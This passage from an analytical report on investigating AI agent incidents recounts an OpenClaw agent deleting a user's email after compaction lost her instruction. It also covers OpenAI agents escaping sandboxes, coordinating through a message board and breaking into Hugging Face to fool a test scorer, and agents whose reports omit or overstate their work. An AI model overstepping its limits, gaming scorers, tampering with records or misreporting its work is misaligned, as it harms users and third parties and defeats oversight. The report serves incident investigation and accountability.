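Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each combination had only 15 runs, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. An agent that looks disobedient may therefore have been given a bad summary. Compaction did not change the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved, but raised it by 33 to 50 percentage points when the rule had arrived in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output.

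Agents can lose track of their own progress as well as their rules. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway, and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the compressed history and finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average. Compression probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the tasks were chosen for the agent's three earlier successes and it got no more steps than an earlier successful run had used. Among the failed attempts, those whose summary lacked something critical were 18.2 percentage points more likely to include repeated work. This is only an association, but it suggests that repeated work is a sign investigators can look for. If the agent in the invented case lists the same fourteen databases at 2.15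 and again at 2.25, it may well have lost the first list.

A summary can also add unsupported claims. In some CompAct-Bench failures, the summariser turned tentative evidence into a settled conclusion. For example, a note that a database "may be a test copy" could become a statement that it is one, and the agent would then have a false belief that came from the summary rather than from its own reading of the evidence.

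Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied such additions in summaries written by the standard summariser of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They gave an agent 90 everyday tasks on simulated apps, such as texting a friend or refunding a payment, ran each task three times, and checked whether each summary entry had a source in the tools' output or the previous summary. Names, numbers and other exact identifiers nearly always had a source, but up to 67.7 per cent of the entries that listed work still to do had none. The summariser had inferred these next steps, and the agent had no way to tell such guesses from established facts.

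They then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that had caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The tools' output didn't support 22 of those entries, contradicted 3, and supported the other 4. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending the film list as the next step, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

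The agent in these runs could still read its original instruction, because the harness never compressed it, so these failures differ from those caused by a lost instruction. In Reason's terms they look like planning mistakes, in which the agent correctly carried out a bad plan from its own summary. The average summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-dos and most runs succeeded anyway, so the 29 runs don't show how dangerous unsupported entries are in general. Removing those entries made the agents 2.1 to 8.9 per cent more reliable, depending on the set-up, which suggests that the entries do some harm, but not much. The 35 failures also came from only ten kinds of task, and language models traced them, although two independent rounds of tracing agreed on whether each failing action had followed an entry.

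In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that an agent's behaviour before a compaction was a poor guide to whether the compaction would do damage. They analysed 590 compactions for which other researchers had run the agent onwards from both the original text and the compacted text. In 344 of them, the agent made more failed or repeated calls over its next three actions when it worked from the compacted text. The data cover a single model with a very small context, but they are a good reason to read the summary rather than blame a compaction merely because it happened shortly before the harm.

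### The OpenClaw case

The best-known incident of this kind involved Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In posts of 23 February 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue described asking an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, Yue wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting her email in bulk. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6.00 pm what was going on, and then telling the agent three times in three minutes to stop, while it kept running commands. She finally ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down.

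Yue knows first-hand what she asked and what she saw, but her diagnosis is less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account of the lost instruction to Yue and doesn't treat it as established. Confirming it would require the summary itself. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she might have missed one. If she had, the agent might have had both instructions in its context and followed the wrong one.

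The agent's own account is weak evidence of whether the rule was in its context during the deletions. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without her approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question contained the rule, so the agent could have given that answer either way. It then wrote the rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that this file survives compaction, unlike the chat in which Yue had given the instruction. Anyone who examined the file the next day without checking when the agent had added the rule might have thought that the agent had known it all along.

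*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in an experiment. The experimenters gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the context once, and the experimenters then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

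The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost. Losing the instruction made deletion much more likely, but the agent deleted no email in most of the sessions that lost it. When the experimenters repeated the instruction right after the compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions out of 100. In one of these failures, it wrote a statement resembling approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. All 100 sessions branched from 20 starting points, so the percentages are less precise than they seem.

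This matters for Yue's case because compaction and unauthorised deletion can both occur without the compaction having caused the deletion. If Yue's diagnosis is right, though, did her agent disobey her, have a lapse, or never know?

An agent can disobey a rule only if the rule was available to guide the act. A rule that had gone from the context and was in no file the agent had read was not available. "Never knew" fairly describes the model when it wrote the first delete command, since it had only its training and the text the harness supplied. It's an odd description of the agent as a whole, which had received the instruction earlier that day. "Lapse" fits the whole agent best, because its task included waiting for approval and it missed that step. "Malfunction" would be wrong if the compaction shortened the text and kept the job moving, as its designers intended.

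A lapse explains the first deletions better than the later ones, so the episode may have begun as a lapse and become disobedience within a minute or two. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01 and told the agent to stop at 6.02 and again at 6.03. If any of these messages was in the model's context when it issued its next command, carrying on looks like a violation, even if the original instruction had been lost. But the harness may have held the messages back until the agent had finished what it was doing, in which case the model had not yet received them. The screenshot shows the order in which the messages appeared in the chat, which may not be the order in which the model received them.

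The agent arguably should also have suspected that Yue might have forbidden the deletions. A model can often tell that it is reading a summary, and people usually want to be consulted before someone deletes hundreds of their emails. Under the Model Penal Code, ignoring that risk would be reckless if the agent had considered it and negligent if it hadn't. It would count as knowledge only if the agent had thought it highly probable that Yue had forbidden the deletions.

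### Forgetting after the act

Forgetting an act can destroy evidence of what the agent knew, and on John Locke's theory of personal identity it can also change who is responsible, though not whether the agent acted knowingly. In the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), Locke argued that a person extends back only as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. He called "person" a forensic term, one used to assign actions to whoever should answer for them. If a man has permanently lost all memory of a crime, then on this view he is the same man who committed it but not the same person, and in strict justice nobody should punish him for it.

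Locke saw that courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he has no consciousness of it when sober. He thought they were right to, because witnesses can prove the deed, but the man can't prove that he has no consciousness of it. On Judgment Day, when everyone's secrets are open, Locke thought that perhaps nobody would have to answer for what they know nothing of. So he separated the truth about a person from what a human court can establish. Even if forgetting ends a man's responsibility, it doesn't follow that he acted in ignorance, since a drunk man can know that he is breaking a window and forget it by morning.

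Thomas Reid made the classic objection to Locke's test in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the test also implies that the general is not the same person as the boy, because he doesn't remember the flogging.

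Paul Grice and other later defenders of Locke answered that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. The general needn't remember the flogging if he remembers being someone who remembered it. Such a chain would connect an agent to its earlier acts through any number of compactions, as long as each summary carried over something from the text before it. A restarted agent would have no such connection if the engineer restored none of the earlier text.

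Reid also pointed out that a man's memory of doing something is good evidence that he did it, but doesn't make it true. He would still have done it if he had later forgotten it.

Courts have agreed with Reid about guilt, but they have also taken seriously how amnesia affects a trial. In July 1959 Guenther Podola shot and killed a London detective, Raymond Purdy. Podola suffered a head injury during his arrest three days later and said he couldn't remember the shooting. A jury decided that his memory loss wasn't genuine, and he was tried and convicted of murder. In *R v Podola* the Court of Criminal Appeal held that even genuine amnesia would not by itself have made him unfit for trial, because he was of sound mind when he came to court and could follow the proceedings. A sleepwalker's case is different because the sleepwalker wasn't conscious of the act while doing it. Amnesia may be evidence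 that something similar happened, but many people forget things they did deliberately.

In *Wilson v United States* (1968), a federal appeals court in Washington considered whether a defendant with amnesia had received a fair trial. Police had chased a car carrying two suspected robbers until it crashed. They found Robert Wilson inside with a fractured skull, and he permanently lost his memory of the robberies. The court did not treat his amnesia as a defence, but it sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether his trial had been fair despite it. The judge was to consider how far the amnesia had kept Wilson from helping his lawyer and giving evidence, whether other evidence could fill the gap, whether the prosecution had helped to reconstruct events, and how strong its case was. If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have proved an alibi had he not lost his memory,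 the judge was to presume that he would have done so.

Most of this list applies to the invented case. A restarted agent that has forgotten the afternoon can't point out that a clean-up script was running at the time, so someone else has to check. The database host may have records that fill the gap, and its willingness to hand them over matters for the same reason the prosecution's help mattered to Wilson. If the remaining evidence fits the script as well as it fits the agent, the agent's confession shouldn't be used to decide which one caused the deletion. An unfair finding would mainly hurt people, such as an engineer who loses her job over instructions that had nothing to do with the deletion.

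### Whether there is still a fact to find

Podola was the same man at the shooting and at the trial. With an AI agent, it's much less clear what "it" refers to in "did it know?". The model's weights still exist, but they may be serving thousands of other conversations, and they hold no trace of the run that deleted the database. That run is over. The restarted agent has at most a copy of the run's text, which the engineer could have given to any other model.

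That is a good reason not to blame or punish the restarted agent for what the earlier run did, but investigators can still ask what the earlier run knew, which is a question about its state at 2.30. Air accident investigators often ask what a dead pilot knew about an engine, and that question has an answer even though the pilot didn't survive.

Judging what a system knew is harder when a run involves more than one agent. Suppose the main agent read the rule about customer data and then started a sub-agent, which never received the rule and issued the delete command. No single context contained both the rule and the command. American courts have faced the same problem with companies. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a bank from escaping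 liability by keeping its staff ignorant. But an engineer needs to fix the rule's failure to reach the sub-agent, and saying that the agents jointly "knew" the rule would hide that failure. It is better to say which agent had which information, and when.

Deleting a log doesn't erase the facts about what an agent believed, even if having a belief is a matter of how best to interpret behaviour, as Dennett held. A deeper objection is that, on this view, if most of the behaviour in those forty minutes has left no trace, there may be nothing to interpret and so no fact about what the agent believed. This confuses the behaviour with the record of it. Donald Davidson, who held a similar view, wrote in 1983 that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. Such an interpreter would know everything the agent did, including what the log missed.

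The agent may have done so little before it deleted the database that even a complete record couldn't show whether it had taken the database for a test copy or misread the rule. An interpreter can still appeal to what the agent would have done. The weights and the context at 2.30 fixed how likely the model was to give any possible answer to any question. So there was a fact about what it would probably have said if asked which databases were live, even though nobody asked and nobody can now find out if the context is gone. If what the agent would have done doesn't separate the two explanations either, its belief was already indeterminate at 2.30, before any records were lost.

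Dennett also questioned whether "before" and "after" are always distinct. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he imagined someone who sees a woman without glasses run past and a moment later is sure that she wore them. Either the observer saw her correctly and his memory changed at once, or an older memory distorted what he saw from the start. Dennett argued that over a fraction of a second there may be no fact about which of these happened, but he accepted the distinction over longer periods. It also applies to compaction, because the harness replaces the text at one step and the model issues a command at another, so one came first even if the log no longer records either time.

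The loss of a log would remove the fact itself only under a much more radical theory. Michael Dummett explored one in "The Reality of the Past" (1969). Under this theory, a statement about the past can be true only if something in the present, such as a memory or a trace, could justify it. He later retreated to the milder view that it is enough if someone suitably placed at the time could have observed what happened. The original theory is awkward for anyone investigating a harm, because a company could delete its files so thoroughly that it would no longer be true that its agent had knowingly destroyed a customer's data.

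## Securing the records and measuring what is missing

A company can accidentally destroy evidence about its agent. In the invented case, the engineer stopped the agent, restarted it and asked what had happened. Stopping it may have discarded log entries that the harness had not yet saved, and the restarted agent may have overwritten the old to-do list. Restoring the customer database from a backup, the natural next step, could erase traces of the deletion from the disk. Before anyone asks what the agent knew, someone has to keep the records from changing and work out how much is missing.

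### What to freeze

Investigators of computer crime copy the shortest-lived records first, as Brezinski and Killalea advised in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002). For an agent, that means the harness's memory, which may hold unsaved log entries and the last full request to the model. Next, the engineer should copy the files that the agent can edit, before starting any new agent that could write to them. Other companies' logs last longer but may have a deletion date, so the company should ask the database host and the model's provider in writing to keep theirs. Re-running the episode properly requires the same model, but a customer doesn't hold the model's weights, so it can only note the exact version and ask the provider not to retire it.

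*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and deployers should keep for an investigation. The list includes complete inputs and outputs, with times and session identifiers, for the model and every other component, such as a filter that screens commands. It also includes the settings that affect the model's random choices and a record of recent changes to the model and the harness. For each tool, it includes the errors the tool returned, how the agent got access to it, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

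Investigators can easily forget the state of the tools. The agent's log could show that it asked for and received a list of databases, without showing that a colleague had swapped two labels that morning.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing records with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. They couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot would have mistaken the email's commands for its user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. This is the same question as whether the agent in the invented case made a mistake or acted knowingly. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text to answer it, but the public advisories left out the sensitive details.

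Whoever copies a file should also compute its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so if it still matches a year later, the copy has almost certainly not been altered. A matching hash does not show that the file was accurate when it was copied, because any false entry already in the log was included when the hash was computed.

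### Privacy and the law on keeping logs

Full logs contain users' private messages, passwords and sometimes medical details, so providers have good reasons to delete them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it.

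As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigating. Agents that could do more harm, such as those with access to users' accounts, would have longer default periods. Published incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the full ones. For customers with zero data retention, they accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible, and they suggest reducing misuse by restricting who qualifies.

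Restricting who qualifies for zero data retention doesn't do much about accidents, though. A hospital has an excellent reason to want it and would probably qualify, and an agent working there could do a lot of harm by accident. The hospital can keep its own log, which solves most of the problem, but that log may contain only a summary of the model's reasoning.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets minimum rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

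None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

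Even then, the Act may not help with the deleted database, because an agent that tidies up test databases probably isn't high-risk. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, so the provider of another kind of system could arguably comply without keeping the system's full context or reasoning text. The Act also excludes research and testing on systems that aren't yet on the market, and the incident of July 2026 began during such work.

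### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began exchanging messages through an internal store of software packages and found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

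OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records on its premises for six days in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

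Identifying the attacker required records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the company was still assessing the damage, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

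The copy of the message board that Wijk and colleagues used dates from 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion and thought significant tampering unlikely, but they couldn't rule it out. A copy made on 14 July would have left less doubt.

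Stopping an intruder can destroy evidence. On 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised the same software store during an earlier test, it took the store offline and preserved its storage. On 20 July it started preserving the files held by the third company and removing them from public view. It also reimaged compromised machines, replacing everything on them with a clean system, and began rebuilding a database and its storage. Reimaging and rebuilding are sensible when an intruder may still have access, but an investigator needs copies of the old disks first.

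OpenAI also encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it. This preserved the model, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't ask it any questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents.

### Listing the records and finding the gaps

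Finding a gap requires some idea of what ought to be there. For the invented case, the investigator's list might begin like this:

| Record that should exist | Who holds it | What the investigator finds | What might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The company | Nothing from 2.10 to 2.50 | The full request sent at 2.51 |
| Commands the database received | The database host | A delete command from an account that the agent and the clean-up script share | The host's record of network addresses |
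| Clean-up script's log | The company | A start time but no end time | The server's system log |
| Summary from any compaction | The company | None, although the run was long enough to need one | The provider's copy of later requests |

Some gaps are visible in the log itself, such as a jump in the timestamps or a tool result with no matching request. Others can be found only by comparing the log with outside records. For example, the host may have recorded a delete command that is missing from the agent's log.

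The instructions belong on the list too, because they are often the standard for judging whether something was a mistake. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt the company gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions made clear that each agent should use only one specified flaw. That is enough to show that attacking another company was outside the task, but finer questions would depend on the exact wording.

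In the Hugging Face incident, some gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's sandbox to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the agent's transcript and its memory of that period, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent's reasoning text shows that it noticed messages it had written but didn't remember sending. An agent that read a warning before a reset may therefore no longer have known about the warning, and its transcript might not show that it had read it.

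The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, giving only approximate times for the start and end of a run. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for instance in a web server's reply, and spaced the steps between them evenly. If step *a* happened at time $t_a$ and step *b* at time $t_b$, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

$$t_k=t_a+\frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

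Suppose an agent saw that a clock read 2.10 at step 40 and 2.50 at step 60. The formula puts step 50 at 2.30. But if one of the twenty steps was a half-hour backup, step 50 happened at about 2.15 if the backup came after it, or about 2.45 if the backup came before it.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered times that were easy to estimate because other known times were close by. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For the ten actions at which the agent had seen a clock, the recorded times were right to within seconds. For the other ten, which fell between clock sightings, the estimates were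 within a few minutes.

An error of a few minutes in the timestamps hardly matters when working out when the attack began. But if one agent's warning is recorded a minute before another agent's action, the same error means the investigator can't tell which came first. If both events are in the same transcript, the investigator can usually tell from the order of the steps, without timestamps.

Selecting transcripts can leave a much larger gap in the records than a crash does. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. They then sampled messages from the board and tried to trace them to transcripts in the set. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them,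 and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

A search for signs of intrusion may miss an agent that read about the attack but did not take part, even though that agent's reasoning might show what the others could have understood. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. With this wider set, Wijk and colleagues could trace messages from writer to reader, and they also found that agents had altered some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

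### Estimating how much is missing

To measure the wider set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent, which could make errors of its own, search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found only the agent responsible, usually because the transcript had ended too early or a reset had erased that stretch. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101 messages, so one of the smaller counts is presumably off by one.)

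They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 per cent of it. An investigator can therefore identify nearly all the agents involved and still have no record of about one in fourteen of their actions. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the loss from resets at 3 to 4 per cent, which is consistent with the sample.

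This check works because the board and the transcripts were separate records. But OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by looking for contact with the board, and the sample also came from the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample, so the check wouldn't reveal it.

The logs kept by Hugging Face, the target of the attack, are a useful check. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of about 17,600 actions that it was "able to recover" from the agents' logs on an outside server. The company matched these actions with its own records. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives the same figure as the number of actions that the AI took, without the qualification that these were the actions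 Hugging Face could recover.

Two incomplete lists can also give a rough estimate of what is on neither. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ events and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Biologists use this formula to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the agent's log lists 240 database commands, the host's log lists 200, and 180 appear in both. The estimated total is about 267 (240 × 200 ÷ 180). The two logs together contain 260 different commands, so about seven are probably in neither. The formula assumes that a command missing from one log is no more likely to be missing from the other. A network failure that interrupted both logs would break that assumption and make the estimate too low.

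A random sample has its own margin of error, as a hypothetical calculation shows. An agent works for fifty hours, and the host's log lists 2,000 of its commands. An investigator picks 100 at random and finds 97 of them in the agent's log. The best estimate is that the agent's log contains 97 per cent of the 2,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 91.5 to 99.4 per cent. The lower end is the value of *p* that solves

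$$\sum_{k=97}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{100-k}=0.025$$

If the log contained only 91.5 per cent of the commands, the lower end of the interval, an investigator would have a 2.5 per cent chance of finding 97 or more of the sampled commands in it. The upper end is the percentage at which the chance of finding 97 or fewer is 2.5 per cent.

Between 12 and 170 of the 2,000 commands are therefore likely to be missing from the agent's log, and a single command can delete a database. The sample can also miss a gap entirely. If the agent worked at a steady pace, a forty-minute gap contains about 1.3 per cent of its commands, and there is roughly a one in four chance that none of them will be among the 100 sampled. Random sampling is good for measuring the average loss, but to find out whether the record of the decisive hour is complete, the investigator has to check every entry from that hour.

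The same method, applied to the real sample, gives an interval of about 86 to 97 per cent for the 93 actions found, and one starting at 94.6 per cent for the 99 messages with an identified agent. So "well over 95 per cent" is most likely right for the messages, but a sample of 100 is slightly too small to establish it.

### Whether the gaps are random

Losing 3 per cent of a log is harmless for many purposes if the losses have nothing to do with what the agent was doing. "Inference and Missing Data" (Rubin, 1976) set out the standard way of thinking about this. Records are missing completely at random if their loss is unrelated to anything of interest, as when a faulty disk drops one entry in thirty. They are missing at random, a rather confusing term, if the surviving data explain the pattern of losses, as when a log loses more entries at busy times but every entry at a given level of activity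 is equally likely to survive. They are missing not at random if the chance of losing an entry depends on its content even after accounting for the surviving data, as when an agent deletes the entries about its forbidden actions.

The surviving entries can show that losses aren't completely random, but they can't prove that the content of the lost entries had no effect on whether they were lost. An investigator needs outside records or a good understanding of how the logging works to establish that.

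Crashes often cause losses to cluster, because each crash wipes out the unsaved log entries from just before it. If half of all commands that delete a live database crash the harness before it can save them, the log could contain 97 per cent of all commands but only half of the ones that matter most. In the invented case, the harness might have saved a batch at 2.10, crashed when the customer database disappeared at 2.30, and started logging again at 2.50. The deletion would then have caused the gap in the log, without anyone trying to hide it. But the clean-up script could have caused the same crash, so the gap wouldn't show what deleted the database.

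Wijk and colleagues found that the resets behind the losses in the Hugging Face incident came in waves, with two large ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data to the agents at 4.38 am on 11 July. The average loss of 3 to 4 per cent may therefore understate how much is missing from the hours just before the break-in. A large share of the agents' runs also ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. They saw weak signs that the agents' own experiments had set off some of the resets. If so, the agents' conduct affected which parts of their transcripts survived.

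To check whether the losses are related to the harmful act, an investigator can compare the share of entries missing around the time of the act with the share missing at other times, and look at what each agent was doing just before its record stopped. The investigator can also test, on a copy of the system, whether the act itself interrupts the log. If losses are no more common near the act than elsewhere, and nothing about the act disturbs the logging, the average share of entries that survived, such as 97 per cent, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the deciding entry survived.

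### Missing or not found

Some records that seem to be missing are somewhere nobody has looked. In April 2019, a Tesla with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, which said it didn't have some of the key crash data.

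In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash in *Benavides v Tesla* and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The Washington Post reported that month that the plaintiffs had brought in a hacker, who found the crash data on a computer taken from the car. The car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the collision, and Tesla later found its own copy on its servers. The company denied having hidden it on purpose. Courts have rules about what to infer when a party loses evidence, but the evidence in this case had survived.

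Something similar happened on a much smaller scale at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and the other 12 seemed to come from agents outside their set. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced three more.

Each entry in a list of gaps should therefore include who searched, where, how and on what date. In the invented case, "no log from 2.10 to 2.50" might mean that the harness never recorded those forty minutes, or only that the engineer looked in one folder. The harness may have sent a copy to a monitoring service, a nightly backup may have saved the file before someone deleted it, or the disk may still hold the unsaved batch in a temporary file.

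## Checking the system's own account against the log

Once a company has recovered what it can of an agent's log, it can check the agent's account of its work against the log. A single sentence of that account can mix true and false claims, so the investigator first splits it into claims that can be checked separately. In the invented case, the agent answered "I made a mistake", which doesn't specify any action. At most, this implies that the agent issued the delete command and that its instructions prohibited doing so, and the investigator has to check both.

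Suppose the same agent had tidied up some other databases the day before and finished normally. Its log lists ten actions. The agent read its instructions, listed the databases, looked up recent log-ins for `test_01` and then for `test_02`, backed up `test_01`, deleted `test_01`, deleted `test_02`, restarted the web server, listed the databases again and wrote a note. Its final report, which makes six claims, reads, "I backed up and deleted test_01 and test_02. I didn't touch the web server, and everything is working."

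| Claim | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backed up `test_01` | A backup (action 5) | Supported |
| Backed up `test_02` | No backup | Unsupported |
| Deleted `test_01` | A deletion (action 6) | Supported |
| Deleted `test_02` | A deletion (action 7) | Supported |
| Didn't touch the web server | A restart (action 8) | Contradicted |
| Everything is working | No action that tested this | Unsupported |

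The investigator can also count what the report leaves out. If *L* is the set of logged actions and *R* the set of claims in the report, omission is the share of actions that no claim matches:

$$\text{Om}(L,R)=1-\frac{|\{a\in L:\ \text{some claim in } R \text{ matches } a\}|}{|L|}$$

Three of the ten actions have a matching claim (the denial doesn't count as reporting the restart), so omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Six of the seven unreported actions are routine steps nobody would want to read about, such as listing databases, but the seventh is the restart.

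A single surviving log entry can confirm that the agent backed up a database, but only a complete log can confirm that it left something alone. In the invented case, the log is blank from 2.10 to 2.50, so "I didn't touch the customer database" would pass a simple search for contradicting entries. A claim to have made a backup at 2.20 would fail a simple search for supporting entries, even if it were true. Both statements should be marked "can't tell".

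### How much reports leave out

The omission formula comes from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which applied it to 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. A language model split the agents' final messages into 20,641 claims. About 63 per cent of these described actions, 32 per cent described outcomes such as "all tests pass", and 5 per cent were denials. If a claim named a file or a command, fixed rules matched it to the log. A language model judged most of the others.

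Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. This mostly reflects how short the reports were relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a claim like "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as covering only one. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore can't score below 0.932, however honest it is. The median score was 0.949.

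Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model each report by itself and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list against the log with a measure called F1, which is twice the number of matching items divided by the combined length of the two lists. The median score was 0.143 and the mean was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length also limits this score, since a list of four actions, all correct, would score only 8/63, or about 0.13, against a log of 59.

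A summary has to leave things out, since a developer who asked for a bug to be fixed doesn't want to hear about thirty files the agent read. High omission isn't a sign of trouble either, as omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An investigator would learn more by listing the actions that someone would have wanted to know about and checking whether the report mentions them. The list may be short, since only 0.3 per cent of the tool calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

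The investigator has to compare the log with the task as well as with the agent's claims, because a report can mislead by leaving out what the agent didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which an agent never opened 25 of the 100 files. The agent's report listed what it had covered without claiming to have read everything, and it didn't mention the 25 files. Every claim in such a report could be true and a reader would still believe the audit was complete. Comparing the claims with logged actions wouldn't reveal the omission, because the log has no entry for a file that the agent never opened.

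### Reports that follow the plan

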